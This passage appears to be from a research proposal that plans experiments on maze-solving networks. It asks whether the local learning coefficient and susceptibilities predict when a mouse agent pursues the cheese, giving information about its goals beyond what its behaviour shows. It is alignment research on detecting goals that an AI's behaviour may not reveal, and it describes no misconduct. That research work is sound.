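Researchers could train 200 networks from different random seeds, varying the cheese's position within the 5 × 5 cells nearest the top-left corner. The position has to vary for a probe to learn to detect it. They would keep only networks that do equally well on these arrangements, and set aside all pictures with the cheese elsewhere. They would then try to predict how often each mouse reaches the cheese in the pictures they set aside. If almost all the mice behaved alike, the researchers would have to change the size of the training region until both success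 and failure were common.

For each network, they would record its move probabilities on the training pictures, the accuracy of the probe, and how often editing the represented position redirects the mouse. They would fit a formula on half of the networks to predict the outcome from these measurements, and test it on the other half. They would then add the LLC of each layer and the susceptibilities to the training pictures, and check whether the predictions for the second half improved. The loss should be the divergence from the trained network's own predictions, which Ji and colleagues used.

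The researchers would need to check that the sampled networks still behave like the trained one. They should try average curvature in the formula before the LLC, since it may account for any improvement and takes much less computation. They should also compare networks at the same stage of training, because a trend shared by all of them could otherwise be mistaken for information about goals. If estimating the LLC took about five hours per network, as in the experiments by Elliott and colleagues, the estimates for whole networks would take about 1,000 hours on a graphics processor. Estimates for separate layers would take additional time.

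Even if the predictions didn't improve, geometry might still help researchers decide where to intervene. They could rank the components by LLC, edit the highest-ranked ones, and check whether this redirects the mouse more often than editing the same number of components chosen at random or by curvature.

In a second version, the researchers would train networks of several architectures to imitate a single table of move probabilities for all 14,520 arrangements. Every definition based on the policy would then give the networks the same score, so behaviour could not distinguish them. The researchers would next add walls to the grid, retrain each network, and record how many episodes it needs to find its way around. A network that already predicts where its moves lead should learn faster than one that has memorized the table. If LLCs measured before the walls were added predicted which networks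 learned faster, after allowing for architecture, they would contain information about the networks that no test in the open grid could provide.
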